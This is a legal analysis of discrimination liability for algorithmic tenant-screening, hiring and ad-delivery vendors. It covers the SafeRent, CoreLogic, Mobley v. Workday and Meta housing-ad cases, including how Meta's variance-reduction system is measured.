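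In July 2023, six days after CoreLogic won its trial in Connecticut, Judge Kelley refused to dismiss the discrimination claims against SafeRent. Kelley reasoned that, if the allegations were true, SafeRent "effectively controls the decision" because it alone determined how to calculate the scores. The plaintiffs had no figures on how often SafeRent's score rejected Black and white applicants, but they cited median credit scores for 2021 of 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers. Kelley thought it reasonable to infer that a score based largely on credit history would reproduce that gap, and did not expect the plaintiffs to plead the exact weights when SafeRent kept them secret.

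Kelley dismissed a claim under the state's consumer protection law but let the state discrimination claims proceed. Massachusetts forbids discrimination against voucher holders and forbids anyone to "aid" or "abet" housing discrimination. A vendor there could therefore also be liable for helping with a refusal, even if the landlord made the decision.

The case settled before the allegations were tested at trial. Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), SafeRent agreed to pay up to $2.275 million. Of this, $1.175 million covered payments to rejected voucher holders in Massachusetts, awards to the two named plaintiffs, and administrative costs. The remainder, up to $1.1 million, was for the plaintiffs' lawyers.

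SafeRent also agreed to change its practices for five years. According to Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024), it will leave out the score and any accept-or-decline recommendation based on one, and customers who request a score must certify that the applicant does not have a voucher. ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement* adds that a third party acceptable to the plaintiffs must validate any new score.

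Cohen Milstein, a law firm for the plaintiffs, gives differing accounts of where the limits apply. Its case page describes protection for voucher holders in Massachusetts, while a news item on its site describes limits for voucher holders nationwide.

SafeRent denied wrongdoing. The *Final Approval Order* (US District Court for the District of Massachusetts, 2024) specifies that nobody may use the settlement as evidence that SafeRent was at fault.

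### How much weight each case carries

The SafeRent decision is much weaker authority than the CoreLogic ruling because it only refused to dismiss the case, which means the plaintiffs would have a valid claim if they could prove what they allege. The Connecticut court had also refused to dismiss the CoreLogic claims in 2019, reasoning that screening decided who was qualified to rent. By the time Kelley relied on that decision in the SafeRent case, the same court had heard the evidence and found for the company.

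The SafeRent settlement did not decide any legal question. A company may settle to avoid the cost of a trial, and the agreement binds only the parties and the class members who did not opt out.

The CoreLogic ruling, by contrast, binds federal trial courts in the Second Circuit's three states. Courts elsewhere, including those in Massachusetts, which is in the First Circuit, can treat it as persuasive but do not have to follow it. As of June 2026, Law360's list of its coverage of the case, *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. Corelogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC*, had no entry after the February ruling, though that does not rule out a request for rehearing or Supreme Court review. The usual 90 days to seek Supreme Court review ended on May 21, unless a rehearing request or an extension moved the deadline.

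CoreLogic won because it contributed so little to this particular refusal. The Act can apply to companies that don't make the housing decision, so Law360's summary of the ruling, that the company was not liable because it did not make that decision, is too broad.

### What separates the two products

The same company sold both products, so the comparison is about their design.

| | CrimSAFE | SafeRent Score |
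|---|---|---|
| Who chose the criteria | The landlord, for each type of record | SafeRent. The landlord chose only the minimum score |
| Who set the weights | Nobody. A record either fell within the landlord's lookback period or did not | SafeRent, which kept them secret |
| What the landlord saw | The full record, unless it chose to hide this from staff | A score and a result, without the weights |
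| Could the landlord remove the disputed feature? | Yes, by setting the lookback period for such charges to zero | No |
| Where these facts come from | Findings after a trial | The plaintiffs' allegations |

The fourth row is probably the most important, although neither court put the question that way. Arroyo objected to refusals over pending charges, and WinnResidential could have stopped those by changing a setting. Louis objected to a score that left out her voucher. Her landlord could have lowered its minimum from, say, 600 to 500, but that would also have let in applicants with the same credit problems and no voucher, and SafeRent still would not have counted the voucher.

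SafeRent could argue under the first-step rule that a landlord still chooses to buy the score, sets the minimum and can approve someone who falls below it. If any later decision by the landlord is enough to break the chain of causation, SafeRent is no more liable than CoreLogic was. But that reading would protect almost every vendor that leaves the final decision to the landlord, and it is hard to reconcile with the court's reasons for rejecting the cat's paw argument, which depended on the landlord having chosen the criteria. A court that applied those reasons to the SafeRent Score would have to consider that SafeRent, not the landlord, decided how the score treats vouchers.

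### How a vendor's design affects its risk

A vendor that wants to stay close to CoreLogic's position can leave every criterion to the landlord, show the underlying records by default, and describe a match as something to check instead of a refusal. Default settings need particular care, because if a vendor let landlords skip configuration, the vendor would have set the policy that rejected people. CoreLogic required its customers to fill in the settings, and warned in a training slide that "Failure to configure will result in high declines."

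Automatic refusals add to a screening company's risk of liability. CrimSAFE could email refusal letters automatically after a delay in which the landlord could cancel them, though WinnResidential did not use this feature at Arroyo's building. The trial court saw the delay as the landlord's chance to review the application. A product that sent refusals instantly would not give the landlord that chance.

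A screening company's contract protects it less than the design of its product does. Under CoreLogic's contract, the landlord was solely responsible for complying with the law, and neither company was the other's legal agent. The trial court counted this in CoreLogic's favor, but the contract also matched the way CrimSAFE worked. The same terms would protect a vendor less if the landlord could not inspect its score, especially if the vendor advertised, as SafeRent allegedly did, that its product could "automate human judgment".

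This gives vendors an uncomfortable incentive to leave the screening criteria to landlords. CoreLogic was safer because it let landlords screen on almost any record, including the kind of charge that HUD had just warned them about. A vendor that removed those charges would be making more of the decisions itself, but its added risk would be small because it would reject fewer people and so cause less disparate impact. The risk would be greater if it chose criteria that reject more people, or left out something that would have helped them, such as a voucher.

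The screening company in the invented voucher case is closer to SafeRent than to CoreLogic, because it chose the records and the weights, while the property manager set only the cut-off. It also could not claim that a person had considered the application after seeing the score. It could still argue that the manager chose the cut-off and chose to let software act on it. The applicant could best answer with figures for each stage, if these showed, as in the earlier example, that nearly all the disparity came from the score.

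## When a hiring-software vendor is the employer's legal agent

The Fair Housing Act does not specify who must obey it, so the case against CoreLogic depended on causation. Title VII and the age and disability statutes do list who must comply, and a company that sells hiring software to other businesses is not clearly among them. It may still be covered as an employer's agent, because all three statutes include "any agent" in their definition of "employer".

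Title VII's coverage of an employer's agents has two possible readings. It may only make an employer liable for what its legal agents do, as landlords are under *Meyer v. Holley*. Or it may make the legal agent an employer too, so that a rejected applicant can sue the vendor directly. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), a case about a pension plan that took larger contributions from women, the Supreme Court said in a footnote that an employer cannot avoid its responsibilities by "delegating discriminatory programs to corporate shells", because Title VII applies to any agent of a covered employer. The Court was discussing the employer's duties, so the remark fits either reading.

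A few appeals courts have adopted the second reading. In *Spirt v. Teachers Insurance and Annuity Association* (1982), the Second Circuit applied Title VII to a pension administrator whose mortality tables gave men larger benefits, because the employer had handed it responsibility for those benefits. In *Williams v. City of Montgomery* (1984), the Eleventh Circuit applied Title VII to a local personnel board that exercised powers an employer normally keeps. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the question is whether the law can treat a software company the same way.

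### The complaint against Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He graduated in 1995 from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's software to take applications, and has been rejected every time. One application was to Hewlett Packard, where he was already a contractor, for a job whose requirements allegedly matched the work he was doing. He sent another to the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected by 1:50 a.m. These details come from Judge Rita Lin's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. She had to accept them as true at that stage of the case.

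Mobley sued in February 2023 and named Workday as the only defendant. Because the employers that rejected him all used Workday, he could challenge all the rejections in one case. But his federal claims would fail unless the statutes covered Workday itself. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Lin dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 because he had not alleged enough to show that Workday was an employment agency, a legal agent or an indirect employer, but allowed him to amend it. He filed a fuller complaint a month later.

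### The July 2024 order

On July 12, 2024, Lin let part of the new complaint go ahead but rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency. The statutes reserve that term for those who regularly "procure" workers for employers or, under Title VII and the disability statute, jobs for workers. Lin held that screening people who have already applied is not the same as finding them. Mobley had found the vacancies himself, on sites such as LinkedIn, and dealt with Workday only once he had decided to apply.

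Lin also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. Mobley argued that Workday knew its tools had discriminatory effects, but in the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, a plaintiff must show that the defendant intended the effect. She said he could ask to restore these claims if documents from Workday showed that intent. A California claim for aiding and abetting failed because Mobley had not said which employers discriminated or how Workday knew about it.

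The disparate-impact claims survived on the legal-agent theory. Lin reasoned that a company becomes an employer's legal agent for this purpose when the employer delegates to it a function that employers traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants. Mobley had alleged that Workday's software used AI to recommend some candidates and reject others, and did more than apply the employers' criteria "in a rote way". The late-night emails made it plausible that no person was involved.

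Her counterexample was an employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and reject everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker would not be the employer's legal agent, because its product takes no part in deciding whom to hire. An email provider would not be an agent either if the employer used its service to send the rejections.

Lin also saw a gap in the law. Suppose a vendor deliberately built a tool that screened out graduates of historically Black colleges and did not tell its customers. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin wrote that if the vendor was not liable either, it appeared that nobody would be. The graduates could still bring disparate-impact claims against the employers, which narrows the gap somewhat. But they would have to sue each employer separately, and each could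 truthfully say it had not known about the screening.

Lin concluded that Workday, the company, was a legal agent, which is consistent with the *Restatement*'s view that a program is an instrument. Her statement that the statutes draw no distinction between delegating work to "an automated agent versus a live human one" could be misread as meaning that the software itself was the legal agent.

### The age collective

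The age statute allows people with similar claims to sue together in a "collective". People have to opt in to a collective, unlike an ordinary damages class, which includes them unless they opt out, so the first step is to tell them about the case. On May 16, 2025, Lin's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) approved a nationwide notice to people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since September 24, 2020 and been "denied employment recommendations".

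Workday replied that the group had no members, because its software does not recommend anyone. Lin pointed to Candidate Skills Match, which compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". She said a low score could count as a denied recommendation, even if Workday was right that its system could not reject anyone unless the employer acted. The collective is limited to people whose applications Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened. The result must have been something other than a recommendation to hire, and it must either have reached the employer or been an automatic rejection.

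Lin kept the spreadsheet limit, so the collective excludes applicants whom Workday's software screened out using only criteria that the employer chose. An employer might set a rule that rejects anyone who lacks a required license, and Workday's system could apply it at 1:50 a.m. without any AI. The speed of the late-night emails therefore shows that a machine sent them, but not whether it applied the employer's criteria or Workday's.

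Sources disagree about the size of the case. Lin quoted Workday's brief as saying that "1.1 billion applications were rejected using Workday" in the period. *Algorithm as Agent*, by the legal scholar Cheng-chi (Kirin) Chang (2026), gives the same number as applications processed. Lin called the figure a rough estimate that ignored the limits on who could join the case. It counts applications rather than people, and it does not measure how many applications Workday's AI scored or how many people the AI put at a disadvantage.

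On July 29, 2025, Lin extended the collective to applicants whom employers had assessed with HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024. According to Chang, HiredScore generates recommendations for recruiters to review, and Workday objected that it was a separate product on a separate platform. Lin left any differences between the algorithms to be considered later. HR Dive reports that she also ordered Workday to provide a list of customers that had enabled HiredScore's AI features.

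These rulings are weak evidence about the merits. Preliminary certification requires little more than plausible allegations, and its only direct effect is that people receive a notice. No court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone, or that Workday was in fact a legal agent.

### The 2026 orders

Workday next argued that the age statute does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. The Seventh and Eleventh Circuits have held the same, but their rulings do not bind federal courts in California. Workday also cited *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court ended judges' duty to defer to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes, and argued that the case law favoring applicants had relied on deference to the EEOC.

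Lin rejected both arguments on March 6, 2026. The employment lawyer Heather Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that *Loper Bright* still lets judges find a government agency's interpretation of a law persuasive. In the same order, Lin dismissed the California claims of plaintiffs from other states, with leave to amend, because nothing in the complaint connected them to California. She also dismissed the disability claim of a plaintiff with asthma and a history of cancer, who had not explained how the software could detect either condition.

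The plaintiffs amended their complaint, and on June 22 Lin allowed both sets of claims to go ahead. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by the lawyers Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that the plaintiffs now alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters, and that the tools can pick up signs of illness, such as a gap in employment for medical leave. Lin struck out a new claim based on Workday's use of the same procedures to hire its own staff, because she had not given the plaintiffs permission to add it.

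Workday asked to take the age question straight to the Ninth Circuit. Lin refused in July, and Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that she did so because an appeal at that point would not move the case forward. So no appeals court has reviewed any of these rulings, including the one on legal agency.

On May 29 a magistrate judge ruled that the plaintiffs could not have Workday's bias-testing data, a loss that may matter as much as the agency question. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, explains that Workday's lawyers had selected the data and that the judge held it was protected by attorney-client privilege. The plaintiffs must therefore measure any disparity themselves.

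### Workday's response in November 2026

*Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (BIN 1230, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked Judge Lin to certify class claims in September 2026. On November 10, Workday opposed the request and moved to break up the age-discrimination collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026).

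Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge. It argues that a court could only decide whether it was a legal agent one job at a time, because each customer decides whether to switch on the AI features and how to configure them, and recruiters choose whom to reject. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the people who joined the case. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyze age, because the data obtained from the company did not include it.

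In the July 2024 order, Lin inferred that Workday's software might be discriminating, partly because Workday was the common factor in Mobley's rejections. The plaintiffs' sworn declarations describe applications to 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and nearly 500 that had not, and Workday says both groups responded with rejection or silence. If about four in five of these employers were not using the AI, the common factor in most of the rejections in the declarations was an application form.

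Most job applications probably end in rejection or silence, with or without AI, so the figure would look much the same even if the AI features did some harm. Detecting that harm would require comparing how often older and younger applicants advanced at employers that used a feature and at employers that did not. Workday's observation about missing age data suggests that the plaintiffs have not yet made this comparison. In 2025 Lin suggested using graduation dates in place of age to identify whom to notify, and an expert could perhaps also use them as a substitute for age in the comparison.

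Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

### Can an employer control a black box?

A legal agent has to be under the principal's control, but employers cannot inspect Workday's models or control how they weigh a résumé. On that view, Workday looks like an independent supplier, and the statutory phrase "any agent" does not cover it.

Lin did not answer this objection in the July 2024 order, because she asked whether employers had delegated a traditional function and did not separately examine control. She even counted the lack of control against Workday. In distinguishing an earlier case about supervisors, she noted that Workday's tools were not alleged to be under its customers' tight control, so holding Workday liable would add something to holding the customers liable. A higher court could agree and still conclude that a company its customers do not control is not their legal agent.

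Chang tries to solve this problem by arguing that "agent" in Title VII should have its common-law meaning, as summarized in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*. Chang relies on *Nationwide Mutual Insurance v. Darden* (1992), in which the Supreme Court had to decide whether an insurance salesman was an "employee" under the federal pension statute. The statute gave no useful definition, so the Court applied the common-law test.

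Chang thinks the other elements of legal agency are plainly met, since an employer agrees to the relationship by signing a contract with Workday and posting its vacancies there, and Workday works toward the employer's hiring goals. On control, Chang relies on two comments in the *Restatement*. Under one, a person can be a legal agent even if the principal has no right to control the agent's professional judgment, as with a lawyer and a client. Under the other, a principal that never uses its right of control still has it. Chang thinks employers keep that right because they can reconfigure or disable features, audit results, override individual decisions and end the contract.

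Some of these powers are weak evidence of agency. A householder can end a contract with a plumber, but that does not make the plumber the householder's legal agent. The *Restatement* distinguishes a principal from someone who merely buys a service by the power to give further instructions once the relationship is under way. An employer that changes a setting might be instructing Workday, or it might just be a customer operating a product. A vendor that adjusts its model whenever an employer asks would fit the definition of an agent far better than one that sells everyone the same software.

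After the June ruling, Workday told HR Dive that its customers "maintain full control of their hiring processes". That position is also awkward to defend, because full control by customers would make it easier to call Workday their legal agent if it had taken over part of the work. Workday's best reply is that customers control their own hiring and it merely supplies them with information. To succeed with that argument, it must persuade the court that its scores do not decide anything.

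Chang's argument about *Loper Bright* is stronger. The EEOC had supported Mobley in an April 2024 brief, and Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that the agency cited guidance it later deleted. Chang points out that Lin's reasoning on legal agency relied on the wording of the statutes and earlier court decisions, not on deference to the EEOC, so the end of deference does not weaken it. That seems right. Lin issued the order two weeks after *Loper Bright*, and Workday has directed its *Loper Bright* argument at the age claims. *Darden*, however, also helps Workday. If the common-law meaning governs, a court has to find control, and the July 2024 order did not find it.

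### *Miller v. Maxwell's* and *Raines*

Workday relied mainly on *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993), in which the Ninth Circuit held that supervisors are not personally liable under Title VII or the age discrimination statute. Workday argued that the case rules out separate liability for any legal agent, and that the statutes' phrase "any agent" only makes employers responsible for what others do on their behalf.

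Lin held that Workday had waived the argument by raising it only at the hearing, and she also rejected it on the merits. The Ninth Circuit had reasoned that Congress could not have meant to expose individual employees to liability when it had exempted small employers, and that an employer facing liability would discipline its own supervisors. Neither reason applies to a large software company that its customers do not supervise.

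Her distinction explains the result in *Miller* more persuasively than it explains the opinion's language. The Ninth Circuit also said that the agent provision was meant to make employers vicariously liable, which is Workday's reading. That statement was broader than a case about supervisors required, and a later panel could limit it to individuals. Chang calls Workday's position a regional outlier and cites two Ninth Circuit decisions that applied Title VII to companies other than the original employer. But those companies had taken over another employer, so the decisions do not help much with the meaning of "agent".

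The California Supreme Court faced a similar choice under state law in *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks Medical Group* (2023). Employers had made job offers conditional on passing a medical screening run by U.S. Healthworks. Its questionnaire asked about matters such as mental illness and menstrual problems that allegedly had nothing to do with the jobs. One applicant lost her offer after she declined to say when her last period was. The court held that a business with at least five employees that acts as an employer's legal agent can be directly liable under the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act when it carries out activities the Act regulates.

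In June 2026 Lin relied on *Raines* to reject Workday's argument that its liability under California law must depend on its customers' liability. Maatman and colleagues quote her as holding that Workday is responsible for its "own engagement" in regulated activities. The plaintiffs could therefore still win under California law even if the Ninth Circuit reads *Miller* as Workday does. California's 2025 regulations strengthen their state claim by defining "agent" to cover work done through automated systems. But the California court in *Raines* did not decide how much control the employer must have over the legal agent's actions, so the control objection remains open under state law too.

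### How much the score decides

If a vendor can be a legal agent, courts need a way to distinguish Workday from the maker of a spreadsheet. Chang proposes a test based on how much "decisional weight" the vendor's product carries. A candidate database with no scoring carries none, while software that rejects people before anyone at the employer opens their files carries nearly all of it. The test doesn't cover a developer that publishes a model for others to run, because the employer has delegated nothing to that developer.

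The question is harder when the software only makes recommendations. Chang would treat a score as equivalent to an automatic rejection if recruiters are free to ignore it but almost never do. An applicant could support that claim with the vendor's advertising, such as a promise to cut recruiters' screening time, or with figures showing that nobody below a certain score gets an interview. Chang also cites *Staub v. Proctor Hospital*, the "cat's paw" case, for the principle that a person's final approval does not cancel out a biased input.

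This test is attractive because it looks at what happens in practice, but it makes the vendor's legal status depend on how each customer uses its software. If one employer interviews only people with "strong" scores and another never looks at the scores, Workday would be the first employer's legal agent but not the second's, although it sold both the same feature and may not know how either uses it.

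That would also weaken the plaintiffs' case for suing as a group. In May 2025, Lin held that whether the AI has a disparate impact is a common question, whatever weight particular employers give to its recommendations. If Workday is a legal agent only where employers give the recommendations heavy weight, somebody has to study each employer, which is close to what Workday argued in November. The simpler rule in the 2025 order is better for the plaintiffs because it requires only that Workday's AI took part in the process. That broader rule could also cover a vendor whose scores employers never read.

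### Delegation compared with proximate cause

In the CoreLogic case, the Second Circuit asked whether the tenant's harm resulted directly from the screening company's conduct. Judge Lin asked whether employers had delegated a hiring function to Workday. The tests do not conflict, because the statutes differ in whom they cover. The housing statute applies to everyone, so courts need causation to decide who is too remote to be liable. The employment statutes apply only to listed parties, and courts use delegation to decide whether a vendor is one of them.

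In housing cases, showing that a vendor is the landlord's legal agent helps make the landlord liable, but a plaintiff can sue the vendor without showing this. A job applicant who sues a vendor under the federal employment discrimination statutes must establish agency or a similar relationship before the case can start.

Even so, both tests depend heavily on who chose the criteria and whether a person made the decision. They would probably give the following results for three kinds of product.

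| Product | Delegated hiring function? | Harm at the first step, in housing? |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that applies the customer's own criteria | No. This is the spreadsheet | No. This is close to CrimSAFE |
| Vendor's own score, which the customer's staff may ignore | Possibly. Lin has let the claim proceed | Uncertain. The vendor would say that the customer's decision came in between |
| Vendor's own model, which rejects people automatically | Yes, if the plaintiff proves it | Probably, though the vendor could point to the customer's choice to switch it on |

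The tests are most likely to lead to different results in the second row. Under the 2025 order, a vendor that reports a low score has taken part in the decision even if a recruiter makes the final choice. The Second Circuit gave a landlord's later choices much more weight, although the product in that case applied the landlord's own criteria.

A job applicant who passes the delegation test must still prove causation. Title VII requires proof that the defendant "uses a particular employment practice that causes a disparate impact", and the age and disability claims need a similar link. A vendor could argue that it only supplies the practice and its customers use it, but that argument is hard to maintain once the court has classed the vendor as an employer. Workday also argues that none of the 15,000 has shown an injury traceable to its software, and that argument could succeed even if Workday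 is a legal agent.

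## The case against Meta over who is shown housing ads

A rejected applicant knows she was turned down, but a person who is never shown a housing ad does not know what she missed, and the landlord who paid for the ad may not know she missed it either. In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, over its part in choosing who saw housing ads. The parties settled the same day, so no court decided whether a platform is liable for that choice. But the settlement required Meta to measure who was shown housing ads and change how it chose them, and outside researchers have since tested the result.

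### Targeting and delivery

Online advertising has two stages. In the first, targeting, the advertiser describes the people it wants to reach, such as adults within 15 miles of an apartment building. The platform shares in this stage because it writes the options advertisers choose from. According to the government's case, as described in Tech Policy Press' *Facebook Settles Lawsuit Stemming from HUD Discrimination Complaint*, Facebook's options used to include "Hijab Fashion" and "Hispanic Culture", and a housing advertiser could limit an ad to people classified as "Christian" or "Childfree".

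The second stage is ad delivery. Few advertisers can afford to reach everyone in their target audience, so the platform picks some of them. On Meta's platforms it does this with an automated auction each time it has space to show someone an ad. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for an ad's score:

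total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. The advertiser usually sets only a budget and a goal, and Meta's software works out all three figures. If it predicts that men are twice as likely as women to click on an apartment ad, the first part of the score is twice as high for men at the same bid. The ad then wins more of the auctions for men's attention, even though the landlord asked to reach everyone.

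In targeting, the customer picks from options the vendor provides, as with CrimSAFE. Delivery is closer to the SafeRent Score, but the customer has even less control, because a Facebook advertiser sees neither the individual predictions nor the bids. The landlord also makes no further decision after the platform chooses who sees the ad, so a plaintiff would have less trouble with the Second Circuit's first-step rule than Carmen Arroyo had.

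It is less clear whether withholding an ad makes a home unavailable, since the apartment is still open to anyone who asks about it. HUD's 1989 regulations support the plaintiff on this point. Their examples of unlawful advertising included choosing media or locations that deny particular segments of the market information about housing because of a protected trait. That example clearly covers a landlord who advertises only in a newspaper with white readers in order to find white tenants. It is harder to apply to a platform that predicts clicks and ends up with a mostly white audience, since the platform may not have acted because of race.

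### The audits

Most of the public evidence about delivery comes from researchers who bought ads and checked who saw them. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) gave Facebook the same target audience for ads with different content. Ads for lumber-industry jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, while the audience was 85% female for supermarket cashier ads and 75% Black for taxi job ads. The researchers also ran ads with images that looked blank to people but that software could still read. Delivery was still skewed, so Facebook's automated reading of the images must have caused part of the skew before any viewer reacted. Women also cost more to reach, so ads with small budgets were shown to proportionally more men.

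One possible defense is that job ads reach different groups because the groups have different qualifications. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann tested this in 2021 by running paired ads for delivery drivers at two companies. The jobs had similar requirements, but the first company's drivers were mostly men and the second's included more women. Facebook showed the second company's ad to a larger share of women, in line with the existing workforces, but LinkedIn did not.

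These results describe Facebook's system before Meta changed how it delivers housing, job and credit ads. They also could not show whether the software used sex and race directly or only traits correlated with them. That uncertainty matters little for a disparate-impact claim but a great deal for a disparate-treatment claim.

*Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) lists three main causes of skew: predictions of relevance, real differences in how often groups respond to ads, and competition among advertisers. Competition makes it harder to assign fault, because the platform can say that other advertisers drove up the price of reaching women. Under the three-step test, that argument would count at most as a justification, since the effect would remain. The platform also designed the auction that turns the price difference into a skewed audience.

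Corpus and Koenecke also ran the newest audit, which examined Google search ads for a state agency's small-business website. The agency wanted to reach equal numbers of men and women, but between April and November 2024 Google showed the ads more to users it had labeled male. Discrimination law does not cover such ads, but the audit shows that uneven ad delivery extends beyond Meta and social media.

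### From HUD's complaint to the settlement

HUD opened a complaint against Facebook on August 13, 2018. Facebook already faced private suits over its ad-targeting options, and in March 2019 it settled with the National Fair Housing Alliance, the American Civil Liberties Union and others. According to Associated Press' *US charges Facebook with high-tech housing discrimination* (2019), Facebook agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age, gender or ZIP code, and to limit other options that could exclude people by race or ethnicity.

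The private settlements did not change how Facebook's algorithm chose who saw an ad. Peter Romer-Friedman, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, told RISMedia that the "delivery algorithm" was the most significant issue they had not reformed. HUD's charge of March 28, 2019 did cover delivery, and it accused Facebook of "encouraging, enabling, and causing" housing discrimination (HUD, 2019). Facebook chose to have a federal court hear the charge, so the case went to the Justice Department. Facebook and the Justice Department then negotiated for three years.

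In the suit it filed on June 21, 2022, the government challenged three parts of Meta's system, as set out in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*:

- the targeting options based on protected traits
- "Lookalike Audience", later called "Special Ad Audience", a tool that took a list such as a landlord's current tenants and found other users who resembled them
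- the delivery algorithms, which allegedly relied in part on traits such as race and sex to decide who in the target audience received an ad

The government alleged both disparate treatment and disparate impact. For disparate treatment, it said Meta intentionally classified users by protected traits and designed algorithms that relied on them. This avoids the question of whose reason counts when software discriminates, because the alleged reason was in Meta's own design, whether or not any landlord shared it. The disparate-impact claim did not depend on the allegation of intent.

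Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta had to stop offering Special Ad Audiences for housing ads by the end of the year. Facebook had created the tool under the 2019 settlement by modifying Lookalike Audiences for housing ads, but an audit by Sapiezynski and others found that it still produced biased audiences. In 2022 Meta also agreed to keep the limits on targeting, build a new delivery system for housing ads and pay a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act allowed.

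Judge John Koeltl approved the agreement on June 27, 2022, making it a court order that the government could enforce. Meta denied wrongdoing, and the agreement is expressly not a finding of liability, so it has no more weight as precedent than the SafeRent settlement. It also left undecided whether Section 230, which shields online services from being treated as the publisher of other people's content, protects a platform's choices about who sees an ad. A nonprofit has since raised that question in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta*.

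### The Variance Reduction System

Meta calls the new delivery system the Variance Reduction System, or VRS. It works as follows:

1. The advertiser labels its ad as a housing ad. Meta also checks unlabeled ads and refuses to run those that should have had the label.
2. Meta identifies the eligible audience, meaning everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. Each person counts in proportion to the number of ads they saw, so heavy users count for more.
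3. Once enough people have seen the ad, Meta compares the eligible audience with the actual audience. It does this separately for sex and for race or ethnicity.
4. If a group is getting too few or too many of the ad's impressions (the times the platform displays it), the software raises or lowers the bid it makes on the advertiser's behalf for particular viewers.
5. Meta keeps measuring and adjusting while the ad runs.

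Meta takes sex from users' profiles. It does not ask for race, so it uses Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which estimates the probability that a person belongs to each racial group from their surname, the area where they live and census statistics. Meta uses a 50% probability threshold and adds random noise to the totals so that nobody can work out an individual's race from them. The software that adjusts the bids receives a numerical summary of the viewer and the latest measurement for the ad, but not the viewer's race or sex. It predicts whether a higher or lower bid will narrow the gap.

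Meta calculates the size of the gap, called the "variance", by taking the difference between each group's share of the eligible audience and its share of the ad's impressions, adding up the differences without regard to sign, and dividing by two. This is the smallest share of impressions that would have to move between groups for the two distributions to match.

Here is an invented example for an apartment ad with 10,000 impressions.

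| Group | Share of eligible audience | Share of impressions without VRS | Share of impressions with VRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 25% | 15% | 19% |
| Hispanic | 20% | 17% | 19% |
| White | 45% | 58% | 52% |
| Other | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| **Variance** | | **13%** | **7%** |

Without VRS, the differences are 10, 3, 13 and 0 percentage points, and half their sum is 13%. To match the eligible audience, Meta would have to move 1,300 impressions from white users, 1,000 to Black users and 300 to Hispanic users. With VRS, the differences are 6, 1, 7 and 0 points, and half their sum is 7%.

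In January 2023 the parties agreed how often Meta had to keep variance below 10% and below 5%. The targets rose in stages over the year, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's (2023) letter to the court. The table compares the targets with the results in *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) by Guidehouse, the consulting firm that served as independent reviewer. It covers housing ads with more than 1,000 impressions, which were the vast majority.

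| Measure | Target, April 2023 | Target, August 2023 | Target, December 2023 onward | Result, May to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance of 10% or less | 82.6% of ads | 87.2% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance of 5% or less | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race or ethnicity, 10% or less | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race or ethnicity, 5% or less | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

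The invented ad would count toward the 10% target for race but not the 5% target, even though Black users made up 25% of the audience and got 19% of the impressions. That is 76% of their proportionate share, while white users got about 116% of theirs. The ratio of those two percentages is 0.66, which would be well below the 0.8 threshold used in hiring cases under the four-fifths rule.

Variance is an especially weak test when a group is small. If Black users made up 8% of an ad's eligible audience and Meta showed the ad to none of them, the variance would be only 8%, within the 10% limit. The ad would exceed the 5% limit, but Meta is allowed to exceed that limit for 39% of ads.

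### Testing the system

Guidehouse verified that Meta had met every target. Its coverage figures matched Meta's exactly, but it calculated them from totals that Meta supplied. It also tested Meta's method on artificial data and found that the results were sensitive to the probability threshold for race, but accepted Meta's 50% threshold because it is standard. Guidehouse did not buy test ads. Its reports are good evidence that Meta did the arithmetic correctly, but weaker evidence about who saw the ads.

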